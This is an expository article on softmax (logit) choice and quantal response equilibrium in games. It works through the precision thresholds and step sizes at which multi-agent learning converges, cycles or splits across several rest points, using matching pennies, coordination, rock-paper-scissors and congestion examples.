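# Choice precision and convergence when softmax agents learn against each other

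## Softmax choice, precision and what it means for learning to converge

Softmax choice, which economists call logit choice, is a rule for picking among options at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with each option's payoff. The precision λ sets how steeply they rise. At λ = 0 every option is equally likely, and as λ grows, the probability of choosing the option with the highest payoff approaches 1. Economists use the rule to model people who usually but not always do what is best for them. Machine-learning researchers use it in learning algorithms because the randomness keeps an agent trying options that it might otherwise drop too early.

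When several agents use the softmax rule, each agent's payoffs depend on what the others do, so when one adjusts, the others have reason to adjust too. Sometimes the adjustments die down, and sometimes they continue indefinitely. For many games, economists have calculated a critical precision at which the behaviour changes. Their calculations mostly assume that agents respond to exact payoffs. AI agents usually estimate payoffs by trial and error, store their strategies in neural networks and improve them in small steps, so the same threshold may not hold for them.

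### Games and best responses

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which the problem appears. Two players each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, the row player wins 1 from the column player; if they differ, the column player wins 1 from the row player. A payoff matrix lists every combination, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column shows Heads | Column shows Tails |
|---|---|---|
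| Row shows Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row shows Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

One player's gain always equals the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, such as Heads 70% of the time. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. In matching pennies, if the column player shows Heads 70% of the time, Heads earns the row player 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average and Tails earns −0.4, so the row player's best response is to show Heads every time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which both players choose a definite action, because the loser would gain by showing the other side. The only equilibrium is for both players to show Heads half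 the time.

Best responses can change abruptly. If the column player drifts from 51% Heads to 49%, the row player's best response flips from always Heads to always Tails. Under softmax, the row player's choice probabilities change smoothly instead.

### The logit response

Write u(a) for the expected payoff of action a, given what the other agents currently do. The logit response chooses a with probability

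P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / [sum over all actions b of exp(λ·u(b))].

Many authors write β for λ, or use the temperature T = 1/λ. With two actions, the probability of choosing one is 1/(1 + exp(−λd)), where d is its payoff advantage over the other. Only differences between payoffs matter, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the choice probabilities.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, derive the rule from noisy perception. They assume that a player sees each payoff plus a random disturbance divided by λ, and picks the action with the largest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the double exponential distribution, the player's choices follow the softmax formula exactly. Actions with lower payoffs are then less likely, but every action has some probability of being chosen.

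Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates the response to the 70% Heads player above. The advantage of Heads is 0.8, so the row player shows Heads with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.8λ)), which is 0.60 at λ = 0.5, 0.83 at λ = 2 and 0.9997 at λ = 10. If the column player shows Heads 50% of the time, the advantage is zero and the row player also shows Heads half the time at any precision.

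### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined the quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which everyone responds this way and expects the others to do so too. In its softmax form, a QRE is a profile of mixed strategies in which each agent's strategy is its logit response to the others' strategies. They proved that a QRE always exists and that QRE approach Nash equilibria as the noise goes to zero.

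In matching pennies the QRE is 50:50 at every λ and coincides with the Nash equilibrium. The two differ when the payoffs are lopsided. Goeree and colleagues discuss a version in which the row player earns 10 for matching on Heads and only 2 for matching on Tails. In the Nash equilibrium the row player still plays 50:50, because that keeps the column player indifferent. Row players in laboratory experiments choose Heads more often than that. QRE predicts this because a noisy column player plays Heads more than the 10% of the time that Nash equilibrium requires, which raises the row player's expected payoff from Heads.

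A QRE is also an ordinary Nash equilibrium of a game in which each agent receives, on top of its payoff, a bonus of H/λ, where H = −Σ P(a) ln P(a) is the entropy of its mixed strategy. Entropy measures how spread out the strategy is, from 0 for a certain choice to ln n for an even spread over n actions. Moving a little probability from action b to action a changes the expected payoff in proportion to u(a) − u(b) and the entropy in proportion to ln P(b) − ln P(a). At the agent's optimum, the effects on payoff and bonus cancel, so u(a) − u(b) = (1/λ) ln[P(a)/P(b)], which is the softmax formula rearranged. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) states the equivalence in this form. This equivalence is the main link between the economists' theory and AI training, where entropy bonuses are common.

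The same reading limits how far a QRE can be from a Nash equilibrium. At a QRE, no deviation raises an agent's payoff plus bonus, so a deviation can raise the payoff alone by no more than the bonus the agent gives up. The bonus lies between 0 and (ln n)/λ, so no agent can gain more than (ln n)/λ by deviating. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) extends the bound to strategies that are only close to a QRE by adding a term that grows with the distance. This version matters for agents still in training. The (ln n)/λ bound is loose. Solving the softmax formula for the payoffs gives the exact gain from the best deviation as [H + ln(largest probability)]/λ. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) proves an exact result of this kind for any game, including games whose agents have different precisions.

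Garrido-Merchán traces the QRE of a zero-sum game in which the row player earns 2 when both players choose their first action, 1 when both choose their second, and −1 otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the first action 40% of the time. The last two columns below show the exact formula and the bound evaluated at the QRE strategies.

| λ | Row's probability of first action | Column's probability of first action | Largest gain from deviating | Bound (ln 2)/λ |
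|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.418 | 0.387 | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.008 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

The bound can also be used to choose λ. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) picks the largest tolerable gain ε, then sets the precision to at least (ln n)/ε. For two actions and a tolerance of 0.01, λ must be at least about 69. Getting close to Nash equilibrium therefore requires high precision, but convergence problems tend to start at high precision.

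The bonus also makes an agent's progress harder to measure, because the total of payoff and bonus can fall while the agent's choices improve. In Garrido-Merchán's example, an agent chooses among three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. At T = 1, its highest attainable total is 1.68, although it takes the best action only 51% of the time. At T = 0.1, the highest total is 1.0007, and it takes the best action 99% of the time.

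### Precision needs a payoff scale

λ and the payoffs enter the formula only as a product. Multiplying every payoff by k has exactly the same effect as multiplying λ by k. An agent with λ = 0.5 who plays matching pennies for stakes of 20 behaves just like one with λ = 10 who plays for stakes of 1. "λ = 5" on its own therefore carries no information about how sharply anyone is choosing, and a critical precision for a game always refers to a particular unit of payoff.

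Compte (2025) notes in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* that the highest precision λ at which repeated logit response stays stable changes with the payoff units, while the strategies at that threshold do not. Comparing thresholds between two games, or between a theorem and a training run, therefore requires multiplying λ by some measure of payoff size.

### What agents do when they keep responding

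Whether agents reach a QRE depends on how they update. Under full-replacement updating, all agents switch fully to their logit responses to the current strategies at each step. Under gradual logit adjustment, which economists call "logit dynamics", strategies move continuously towards the logit response, and they move faster when they are further from it. Any QRE is a rest point of both rules because every agent is already playing its logit response.

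In the simplest case, play converges to a single rest point from every starting point. This happens in matching pennies at λ = 0.5 under full replacement. If one player starts 20 percentage points away from 50:50, the other responds with a mix about 10 points away, and the first then moves to about 5 points away.

There may also be several rest points. The starting points from which learning converges to a rest point form its basin. Goeree and colleagues use a game in which two players choose high or low effort. High effort lowers a player's payoff by 0.4 but adds 1 if the other player also chooses it. If the other player chooses high effort with probability p, the advantage of high effort is p − 0.4. At λ = 10 the softmax formula has three solutions, with p about 0.02, 0.33 and 0.997. The middle one is unstable, so players who both start above it drift up to mutual high effort, and players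 who both start below it drift down to the lowest solution.

In a cycle, by contrast, the agents never settle. Under full replacement, matching pennies at λ = 2 enters a cycle from almost any starting point. Once the row player plays Heads with probability 0.98, the column player responds with Tails. The row player then switches to Tails, the column player switches back to Heads, and the pattern repeats every four rounds.

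When the learning dynamics are chaotic, the strategies neither settle nor repeat, and two runs that begin almost identically drift apart until one no longer helps predict the other.

Raising the precision λ can make the outcome of learning depend on where players start, or it can prevent convergence. The effort game has a unique QRE up to λ of about 6.9 and three beyond it. Under gradual adjustment every path still converges, but above that threshold the starting point determines which QRE the players reach. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) finds a split of this type at λ = 2 in a symmetric two-action model. In matching pennies the QRE is unique at every precision, as Ma proves for a wide class of zero-sum games, but full replacement no longer converges to it once λ exceeds 1.

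Players who are cycling can also appear to have converged. In the four-round cycle at λ = 2, each player shows Heads exactly half the time on average, which is the equilibrium frequency. Yet at any given moment a worst-case opponent could win about 0.96 per round against either player's current strategy. This amount is the strategy's exploitability, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. Garrido-Merchán reports the same gap between average and current play for fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player best-responds to the other's past frequencies. After 20,000 rounds of matching pennies, the players' average frequency of Heads was 0.5025, but at any moment each was still playing one side with certainty. So "the agents converged" can mean that their current strategies settled or only that their averages did, and a flat curve of average winnings is consistent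 with both.

### The eigenvalue test

A rest point is locally stable if agents who start close to it return. The standard way to test this is to approximate the update rule, which must be smooth, by a matrix that multiplies small deviations from the rest point. The matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks deviations along its characteristic directions. If an eigenvalue is complex, the deviation rotates while it changes size.

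In a repeated map such as full replacement, each round multiplies each component of the deviation by its eigenvalue, so the deviation dies out if every eigenvalue has size below 1 and grows if any has size above 1. In continuous motion, each component grows or shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to the real part of its eigenvalue, so the rest point is stable if every real part is negative. If the largest size is exactly 1, or the largest real part is exactly 0, the eigenvalues alone don't determine stability.

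In matching pennies, the adjustment rule determines whether high precision makes the rest point unstable. If the column player moves a small distance x away from 50:50, the row player's logit response moves λx in the same direction. If the row player moves x, the column player's response moves λx in the opposite direction. The eigenvalues of full replacement are therefore +iλ and −iλ, which are rotations scaled by λ, so the rest point is stable for λ below 1 and unstable above it. Gradual adjustment moves at a speed equal to the logit response minus the current strategy, which subtracts 1 from each eigenvalue. The results, −1 + iλ and −1 − iλ, have real part −1, so the rest point is stable at any precision.

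In the effort game at λ = 10, by contrast, full replacement has eigenvalues of about +2.2 and −2.2 at the middle rest point. Subtracting 1 from the positive eigenvalue leaves +1.2, so agents that adjust gradually also move away from that point. Slowing down can remove instability caused by rotation, but not the direct outward movement here.

Learning can diverge even when the eigenvalues are only slightly larger than 1 in size. Garrido-Merchán studies a continuous game related to matching pennies in which two players each control one number and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that increases their own payoff. With a step size of 0.1, the eigenvalues have size 1.005, and the players' distance from equilibrium grows from 1.41 to 3.83 over 200 steps.

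Garrido-Merchán nonetheless lists entropy regularisation, the general name for adding an entropy bonus, as converging to the regularised equilibrium in all games. This claim is too strong, because the matching pennies calculation is a counterexample for full replacement, and Compte gives others.

### Four things called temperature

Research on AI agents uses the word "temperature" for at least four quantities, and only some of them are 1/λ.

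- The response parameter is T in the softmax formula, and it divides payoffs. In Q-learning, where an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, T divides the estimates instead, and researchers often call it the exploration rate.
- The entropy weight is the multiplier on the entropy bonus in training. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), for instance, calls this weight the temperature of a zero-sum game and arrives at the softmax equations. It equals 1/λ at a rest point. Before training gets there, an agent's strategy may be much more random than the weight implies, or much less.
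- The sharpness of a network's learned outputs is a by-product of training. A policy network ends in a softmax over raw scores, and the scores can be of any size, so the network may play almost deterministically even though the temperature in its final layer is 1. The scores are not payoffs. To get a λ out of them, someone has to compare the network's action probabilities with what the actions actually earn.
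- A language model's sampling temperature divides the model's scores for the next word fragment before the software draws one. The user sets it after training, and its effect on how the model plays a game is a matter for measurement.

An experiment that varies one of these may not vary the others, so a threshold in the entropy weight, for example, is not necessarily a threshold in λ.

A game need not have a single critical precision below which agents settle and above which they do not. In one of Compte's examples, a four-action game, repeated logit response is unstable for λ between 2.62 and 7.24 and stable again above that range. A threshold for one update rule also need not carry over to another. In matching pennies, the threshold is 1 under full replacement, but there is no threshold under gradual adjustment. The algorithms that people use to train AI agents fall somewhere between those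 two rules, moving part of the way at each step and working from noisy estimates.

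## Proofs about exact logit response: which games have a critical precision

The strongest theorems cover agents who know their payoffs exactly and adjust gradually toward their logit response. Without estimation errors or step sizes, whether play settles depends only on the game, the precision λ and the starting point. At low enough precision, play settles in every game. As λ rises, some games keep a single rest point that attracts every path, while in others that point splits into several or play begins to cycle.

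### The guarantee at low precision

A change in the agents' strategies changes their payoffs and therefore their logit responses, and the strategies then move towards those responses. Convergence proofs have to control this feedback. If each round shrinks the change, it dies out. Wang bounds the shrinkage for games in which each action's expected payoff is a constant plus a weighted sum of the other agents' action probabilities. These include all two-player games and all networks of two-player games.

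One part of the loop is the softmax. Suppose the payoff of each action a changes by a small amount v(a). The probability of a then changes by

λ · P(a) · [v(a) − average of v under the current probabilities].

An action gains probability only if its payoff rose by more than this average. Wang shows that the change in probabilities is at most λ/2 times as long as the change in payoffs, where length is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of squares). The factor 1/2 is the largest variance that the entries of a vector of length 1 can have. Two entries of such a vector differ by at most √2, and numbers in an interval of width w have a variance of at most w²/4, so the variance is at most 2/4. The extreme case is two actions at 50% each, with one payoff rising by δ and the other falling by δ. Each probability then moves by λδ/2.

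The other part of the loop is the game. Let N be the largest ratio of a change in payoffs to the change in strategies that causes it. Wang considers only strategy changes that keep probabilities summing to 1, and ignores payoff changes common to all of an agent's actions because they don't affect its choices. For example, paying the row player an extra 100 whenever the column player shows Heads doesn't change N. N is 2 in matching pennies and 0.5 in the effort game.

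Multiplying the two factors gives the theorem. If two strategy profiles are a distance d apart, their logit responses are at most qd apart, where q = λN/2. When λN is below 2, q is below 1 and there is exactly one QRE. There cannot be two, because each would be its own response and the responses to two different profiles must be closer together than the profiles themselves. Gradual adjustment also converges to this QRE from every starting point. Agents at distance d from it move towards a response at most qd from it, so the distance falls at a proportional rate of at least 1 − q.

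Older proofs used 1 instead of 1/2 for the softmax's sensitivity, so they guaranteed convergence only for λN below 1. Wang's constant of 2 holds for any number of agents and actions. A version of the theorem also allows each agent its own precision. However, N usually grows with the number of opponents each agent faces.

Payoffs need not be weighted sums of probabilities. In a three-player game, a payoff can depend on the product of two opponents' probabilities, and in traffic, delays can rise steeply with congestion. A population game consists of one or more large groups whose members choose actions, with payoffs that depend on how many choose each one. *On the Stability of the Logit Dynamics in Population Games* (Cianfanelli and Como, 2023) proves that every such game with smooth payoffs has some precision below which a single QRE attracts all paths. This result is more general but less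 specific. The paper adds that λM < 1 is enough, where M bounds how fast payoffs change with behaviour, so the general case still has the older constant.

### Coordination: one rest point becomes three

Wang's main example shows where the constant 2 comes from. A population chooses between two actions, and each member loses an amount equal to the share of the population that chose the other action. Everyone therefore wants to be with the majority. Let m be the share choosing the first action minus the share choosing the second. The first action's payoff advantage is then exactly m, and the QRE condition becomes

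m = tanh(λm/2),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. The left side plots as a straight line of slope 1, and the right side as an S-curve whose slope at zero is λ/2. Up to λ = 2 they meet only at m = 0, an even split. Beyond λ = 2 the curve starts out steeper than the line and must cross it again on each side, so there are three QRE. At λ = 2.1 the two new ones are already lopsided, at about 69% to 31%. At λ = 3 they are about 93% to 7%.

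Under gradual adjustment, m changes at the rate tanh(λm/2) − m. Near the even split, a deviation shrinks at the rate 1 − λ/2. It halves in about 1.4 units of time at λ = 1 but takes about 14 at λ = 1.9, so a short simulation could easily miss that a population just below the critical precision settles at the even split. When λ is above 2, the even split is unstable, and the population ends up on whichever side it started. Play still converges, because m moves continuously along a line and so cannot cycle.

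In this example N = 1 and the guarantee λN < 2 is tight, so no constant larger than 2 could hold for all games. For a particular game, though, the guarantee can be much stricter than necessary. In the effort game it covers λ below 4, while the QRE stays unique up to about 6.9. This is because the softmax reaches its maximum sensitivity of 0.5λ only at 50:50, and the effort game's extra QRE appear where players choose high effort about 18% of the time and the sensitivity is 0.29λ.

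*An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (Gavin, Cao and Paarporn, 2024) works out every game in which one population chooses between two actions. Only coordination games have a critical precision. When the two actions are equally attractive, the critical precision is 2 divided by the payoff a player loses by choosing differently from everyone else. When they are not, it is given by an implicit formula, which yields the same 6.9 for the effort game. The prisoner's dilemma and games in which people prefer the less popular action each have one QRE at every precision.

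### What strict equilibria imply at high precision

A strict Nash equilibrium is one in which every agent would lose by changing its action. Cianfanelli and Como prove that each strict equilibrium has a locally stable QRE close to it once λ is high enough, and that this QRE approaches the equilibrium as λ grows. Near a strict equilibrium, each agent's best action leads by a definite margin, so at high λ the softmax chooses it almost every time, and small changes in the other agents' behaviour barely alter that probability. At the upper QRE of the effort game at λ = 10, if one player's probability of high effort moves by a small amount x, the other's response moves by only about 0.025x, so deviations die out.

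Together, the results for low and high precision imply that any game with two or more strict equilibria has a critical precision. Play converges to the game's only QRE from every starting point when λ is low, but at least two QREs each attract play that starts nearby when λ is high. At some λ in between, the outcome begins to depend on the starting point.

### Games that settle at every precision

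In other games, raising λ never destroys convergence. *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* (Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2004) proves this for two-player zero-sum games. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until play comes to rest. Play therefore cannot cycle, because a cycle would return the quantity to an earlier value.

Their function measures unrealised gains. At any moment, each player could raise its payoff plus entropy bonus by switching to its logit response. Let V be the sum of these possible gains over both players. V is never negative, and it is zero only at a QRE. Write x and y for the players' current strategies, p and q for their logit responses, and A and B for their payoff matrices. Under gradual adjustment, V changes at the rate

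(p − x)·A(q − y) + (q − y)·B(p − x) − (1/λ)·[D(p, x) + D(q, y)],

where D(p, x) is the sum of (p(a) − x(a))·(ln p(a) − ln x(a)) over all actions a. D is positive unless the two strategies are identical, since the logarithm increases with its argument. The two terms in front are what each player gains or loses because both move at once. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so they cancel and only the negative part remains. V therefore falls at every precision, and play converges from everywhere to the unique QRE.

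Hofbauer and Hopkins also show that the eigenvalues at that QRE have real part −1 at every λ, as in matching pennies, so raising λ only speeds up the rotation. In matching pennies at λ = 10, a deviation circles the equilibrium about 1.6 times while it shrinks by a factor of 2.7.

The result extends to rescaled zero-sum games, which become zero-sum after multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number or adding amounts that depend only on the opponent's action. Since scaling a player's payoffs is equivalent to changing that player's precision, the theorem also covers two players with different precisions. The lopsided matching pennies game belongs to this class. The argument fails with more than two players, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if a bystander with no choices to make pays the others' winnings, without affecting how they learn.

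Contractive games generalise the zero-sum case. In a contractive game, a shift in behaviour does not, on balance, raise the payoffs of the actions that gained users relative to those that lost them. Choosing routes on crowded roads is a typical example. In these games the interaction part of the formula for V is zero or negative, so V still falls at every precision.

Cianfanelli and Como add a class they call monotone separable games. An example is a journey in several stages, each with a choice of parallel roads. A road never becomes more attractive as its traffic grows, and types of driver may differ in how much they mind traffic. A softmax choice over whole routes is the same as a separate softmax choice at each stage, so traffic at one stage evolves independently of the rest. Extra traffic on one road lowers that road's logit share and raises the others by the same total. When distance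 is the sum of absolute differences, these two effects cancel exactly, leaving only the pull towards the logit response. That pull brings any two traffic patterns together at least as fast as exp(−t), whatever the precision. One of their examples is neither contractive nor a potential game, yet all their simulated paths at λ = 100 reach the same QRE.

Potential games have a weaker guarantee. In a potential game, one function Φ of everyone's behaviour summarises the incentives: switching actions increases a player's payoff exactly when it increases Φ. Gradual adjustment increases Φ plus the entropy bonus, so it cannot cycle at any precision, but there can be several QRE, as in the coordination example. Wang shows that the QRE is unique as long as λκ is below 2, where κ is the steepest upward curvature of Φ. For two actions where everyone prefers the less popular one, κ is −1 and the QRE is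 unique at every λ, although N is 1 and the general guarantee stops at λ = 2. N does not account for the direction of the feedback, which here counteracts any deviation.

In supermodular games, higher actions by one player make higher actions more attractive to the others. Joint effort is again an example. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) prove in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* that almost all paths in such games reach some rest point.

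Hofbauer and Sandholm's results also apply to stochastic fictitious play, in which players respond to the average of past play, with small random shocks to their payoffs. As rounds accumulate, each new one changes this average less, and in the long run the players' beliefs about each other follow the same equation as gradual adjustment. These players converge in zero-sum, potential and supermodular games, and in games with a fully mixed equilibrium that resists small groups of deviators. Unlike trial-and-error learners, they know their own payoffs for every action.

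### When a mixed equilibrium becomes unstable

In two-player games outside the zero-sum class, high precision can make a mixed equilibrium unstable. Hofbauer and Hopkins show that, near a QRE, the eigenvalues of gradual adjustment have the form λμ − 1, where μ depends on the payoffs and on how sensitive each player's choice probabilities are at that point. The values of μ come in pairs, +μ and −μ, because each player's payoffs change only with the other's strategy. So either every μ is purely imaginary, which means pure rotation, or at least one has a positive real part. In the second case, the equilibrium becomes unstable when λ rises past the critical precision, where λ times the largest real part equals 1. The values of μ can themselves change if the QRE moves as λ rises.

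In rescaled zero-sum games, every μ is purely imaginary. In games where both players have the same payoffs, the nonzero values of μ are real, so every fully mixed equilibrium is unstable at high precision, and typical paths end near a pure equilibrium.

Hofbauer and Hopkins then prove a converse. They consider a family of noisy responses in which each player maximises its payoff plus a concave bonus that discourages extreme strategies. Logit response is the case where the bonus is entropy. If a pair of strategy changes, one for each player, would together benefit both players, there is a bonus under which that joint change reinforces itself. Among games with an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium, only rescaled zero-sum games lack such a pair. An equilibrium of this kind is therefore stable under every response in the family, at arbitrarily high precision, exactly when the game is a rescaled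 zero-sum game.

A game outside the zero-sum class has some noisy response that destabilises its mixed equilibrium, but that response may not be softmax. Hofbauer and Hopkins cite examples by Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg, with three actions per player, in which a mixed equilibrium is stable under some responses and not others. For softmax, we can determine whether the equilibrium is stable by calculating μ.

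In a game with two players and two actions each, the relevant number for each player is the sum of the two diagonal payoffs in their payoff matrix minus the sum of the other two. If the two players' numbers have opposite signs, as in matching pennies (4 and −4), the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. If they have the same sign, as in the effort game (1 and 1), it is a rescaled game of shared payoffs. Gradual adjustment converges in both cases, so these theorems rule out cycles in two-player, two-action games, apart from borderline games in which one of the numbers is zero, and cycling needs a richer setting, such as a third action.

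### Rock-paper-scissors with a payoff for ties

Let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a tie γ, and let one population play against itself. The uniform mix, with a third of the population on each action, is a QRE at every λ. Suppose the population moves slightly away from it. The payoffs then change in two ways. The tie payoff favours the actions that have become more common, with strength γ. Wins and losses favour the actions that beat them, which turns the deviation through a right angle, with strength √3. At the uniform mix the softmax multiplies payoff changes by λ/3, so the eigenvalues of gradual adjustment are

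(λγ/3 − 1) ± iλ/√3.

When γ is above 0, the real part is negative for λ below 3/γ and positive above it, so the uniform mix becomes unstable as λ passes 3/γ. Because the eigenvalues are complex, deviations then spiral outwards. At γ = 0, the ordinary game, the real part is −1 at every precision.

At γ = 0.5 the critical precision is 6, and above it play that starts away from the uniform mix never settles. The uniform mix is the only QRE. At any other QRE, the logarithms of the three shares, measured from their average, would have to point about 74 degrees away from the shares measured the same way. But both sets of numbers rank the actions in the same order, and two such sets with the same ranking are never more than 60 degrees apart. The state of the population has two free coordinates, so the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem implies that a path that stays in a bounded region and does not approach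 a rest point must approach a closed loop. Just above λ = 6, small deviations from the uniform mix take about 1.8 units of time to complete a cycle.

Hommes and Ochea (2012), in *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics*, showed that gradual logit adjustment can produce stable cycles of this kind in three-action games. The replicator dynamic, under which actions spread in proportion to how much better than average they do, does not generate stable cycles in this way with three actions. They also found games in which extra QRE appear in the interior and then disappear as a parameter changes. In an earlier working paper, *Multiple steady states, limit cycles and chaotic attractors in evolutionary games*, Hommes and Ochea (2010) found a route to chaos in a four-action game under a weighted variant of the logit rule.

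The general guarantee is weak in rock-paper-scissors. N is √(γ² + 3), so at γ = 0.5 the condition λN < 2 covers only λ below about 1.1, while the true threshold is 6. Most of N comes from the rotation, which does not destabilize gradual adjustment at any speed. The Lyapunov function V separates the rotation from the effect of γ. For one population, its interaction term is γ times the squared distance between the current mix and the logit response. By Wang's bound on the curvature of entropy, the negative term is at least 2/λ times that squared distance in magnitude. V therefore falls whenever λγ is below 2, which at γ = 0.5 proves convergence from every starting point for λ below 4. For λ between 4 and 6, the eigenvalues still guarantee that paths starting near the equilibrium return to it.

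If a tie gives a higher payoff than a win, each action becomes a strict equilibrium, because a player whose opponents all choose Rock does best by choosing Rock. Cianfanelli and Como simulate γ = 2, for which the uniform mix becomes unstable at λ = 1.5. As the precision rises in their simulations, the population goes from settling at the uniform mix (λ = 1) to cycling (λ = 2) to nearly everyone choosing the same action (λ = 5). The starting point determines which action that is.

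| Payoff for a tie (γ) | General guarantee holds for λ below | Uniform mix unstable for λ above | Behaviour at very high λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | never | settles at the uniform mix |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 6 | cycles |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.5 | settles near a single action |

Whether a game has a critical precision also depends on whether one population plays itself or two separate agents play each other. Suppose a tie gives both players −0.5, so γ = −0.5. For one population, the real part is −λ/6 − 1, and the uniform mix is stable at every precision. Two separate agents can deviate in opposite directions, which reverses the sign of the interaction. The real part is then λ/6 − 1, so the uniform mix is unstable above λ = 6. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove more generally that in almost any symmetric two-player game, a fully mixed equilibrium is unstable at high precision when both players use the same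 noisy response. A network trained against copies of itself corresponds to the single population, and two networks trained separately correspond to the two agents.

### Cycles from a third player or a changing environment

Three players can cycle with only two actions each. In a game devised by the economist James Jordan, player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Each player wins or loses 1. Near 50:50, a small change in one player's probabilities shifts the response of the player watching it by λ times as much, in the opposite direction for player 3. The eigenvalues of gradual adjustment are λω − 1, where ω is any of the three cube roots of −1. The largest real part is λ/2 − 1, so the equilibrium becomes unstable at λ = 2. Matching pennies, a two-player game with the same stakes, has no critical precision.

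At infinite precision, starting from all Heads, only player 3 wants to change. After player 3 switches to Tails, only player 2 wants to change, and then only player 1, which leads to all Tails. The players then switch back to Heads in the same order. Each of these six combinations has exactly one player who wants to change, so play can only move to the next combination in the cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that every closed cycle of this kind is stable under gradual best response, whatever the sizes of the payoffs, and also under the replicator dynamic. For other repeating sequences, they give an eigenvalue test that a computer can run quickly. Their theorem covers the three-action game in which Lloyd Shapley first showed, in 1964, that fictitious play can fail to converge. In the special case of a closed cycle of only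 four combinations, such as the one in matching pennies, the strategies spiral in to the Nash equilibrium while the best responses keep cycling.

With one population and two actions, gradual adjustment moves along a line and cannot cycle, but a changing environment can add a second dimension, as a third action would. In *The madness of people* (Paarporn, 2023), the population's behaviour alters an environment that in turn alters the payoffs. In one numerical example, the interior rest point is stable until λ reaches about 5.68. A cycle then appears and widens as λ rises, but cycles exist only up to about 7.84. Above that, every path appears to converge to a different rest point, a tragedy of the commons. As in Compte's four-action game, the instability occurs only within a range of precisions, although here the agents adjust gradually instead of jumping to their responses.

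## Proofs about update speed: how the critical precision moves with step size

Gradual logit adjustment is the limit in which agents take infinitely small steps, but learning algorithms take finite ones. Let δ be the fraction of the distance to their logit response that agents move in each round, so that δ = 1 is full replacement and δ near 0 approximates gradual adjustment. The rest points are the same for every δ, but their stability can depend on it.

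At low precision, play converges whatever the step size. When λN is below 2, Wang's factor q = λN/2 is below 1, and repeated full replacement converges to the unique QRE from every starting point, just as gradual adjustment does. A step of size δ multiplies the distance to the QRE by at most 1 − δ(1 − q), so play also converges at every intermediate step size. At higher precision, the step size can determine whether play converges.

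### Rock-paper-scissors in finite steps

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a tie pays 0, if a population deviates slightly from the uniform mix, its logit response deviates from uniform by λ/√3 times as much, at a right angle to the population's deviation. Under full replacement, that response becomes the population's next mix, so small deviations shrink when λ is below √3, about 1.73, and grow when λ is above it. Above √3, play never settles unless it starts exactly at the uniform mix, because no other mix has the uniform mix as its logit response.

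With a partial step, the population gives up a fraction δ of its old deviation and adds a sideways one of length δλ/√3. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the squared length of the deviation is multiplied by

(1 − δ)² + δ²λ²/3.

This is below 1 exactly when δ is below 2/(1 + λ²/3). The inward pull is proportional to δ and the outward drift to δ², so at any precision, deviations shrink if the step is small enough. At λ = 10, the limit on δ is about 0.058. A step of 0.05 shrinks deviations by 0.7% per round, and a step of 0.1 enlarges them by 7%.

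When a rotating deviation starts to grow in this way, a closed loop typically forms around the rest point. Mathematicians call this a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, and *Bifurcation analysis of the rock-paper-scissors game with discrete-time logit dynamics* (2019) studies it for repeated logit response.

The largest stable step falls to zero as λ goes to infinity, so agents who move towards exact best responses should fail to settle at any step size. Hofbauer and Bednarik (2017) found this in *Discretized best-response dynamics for the rock-paper-scissors game*. The uniform mix attracts every path in continuous time, but in discrete time it repels nearby paths even when steps are small, and play ends up in a ring around it. In *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics*, Gaivão and Peixe (2019) also prove that every path converges to one of finitely many periodic paths.

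### Overshooting on two roads

Finite steps can also destabilise a rest point without rotation. Suppose drivers choose between two roads, and the travel time on each equals the share of drivers who use it. The only QRE is an even split. Cianfanelli and Como proved, for parallel roads, that gradual adjustment reaches the QRE at every precision.

Let m be the share on the first road minus the share on the second. Under full replacement, m becomes −tanh(λm/2) the next day, a function with slope −λ/2 at the even split. The imbalance therefore reverses each day, and when λ is above 2, a small one also grows. At λ = 3, a 60:40 split becomes 35:65 the next day and 71:29 the day after. The traffic ends up alternating between 93:7 and 7:93.

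*Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) proves that these are the only two outcomes under full replacement, even when the two roads have different costs. Every path converges to the rest point below the critical precision, and almost every path converges to a two-day cycle above it. The rest point in this game is therefore globally stable whenever it is locally stable.

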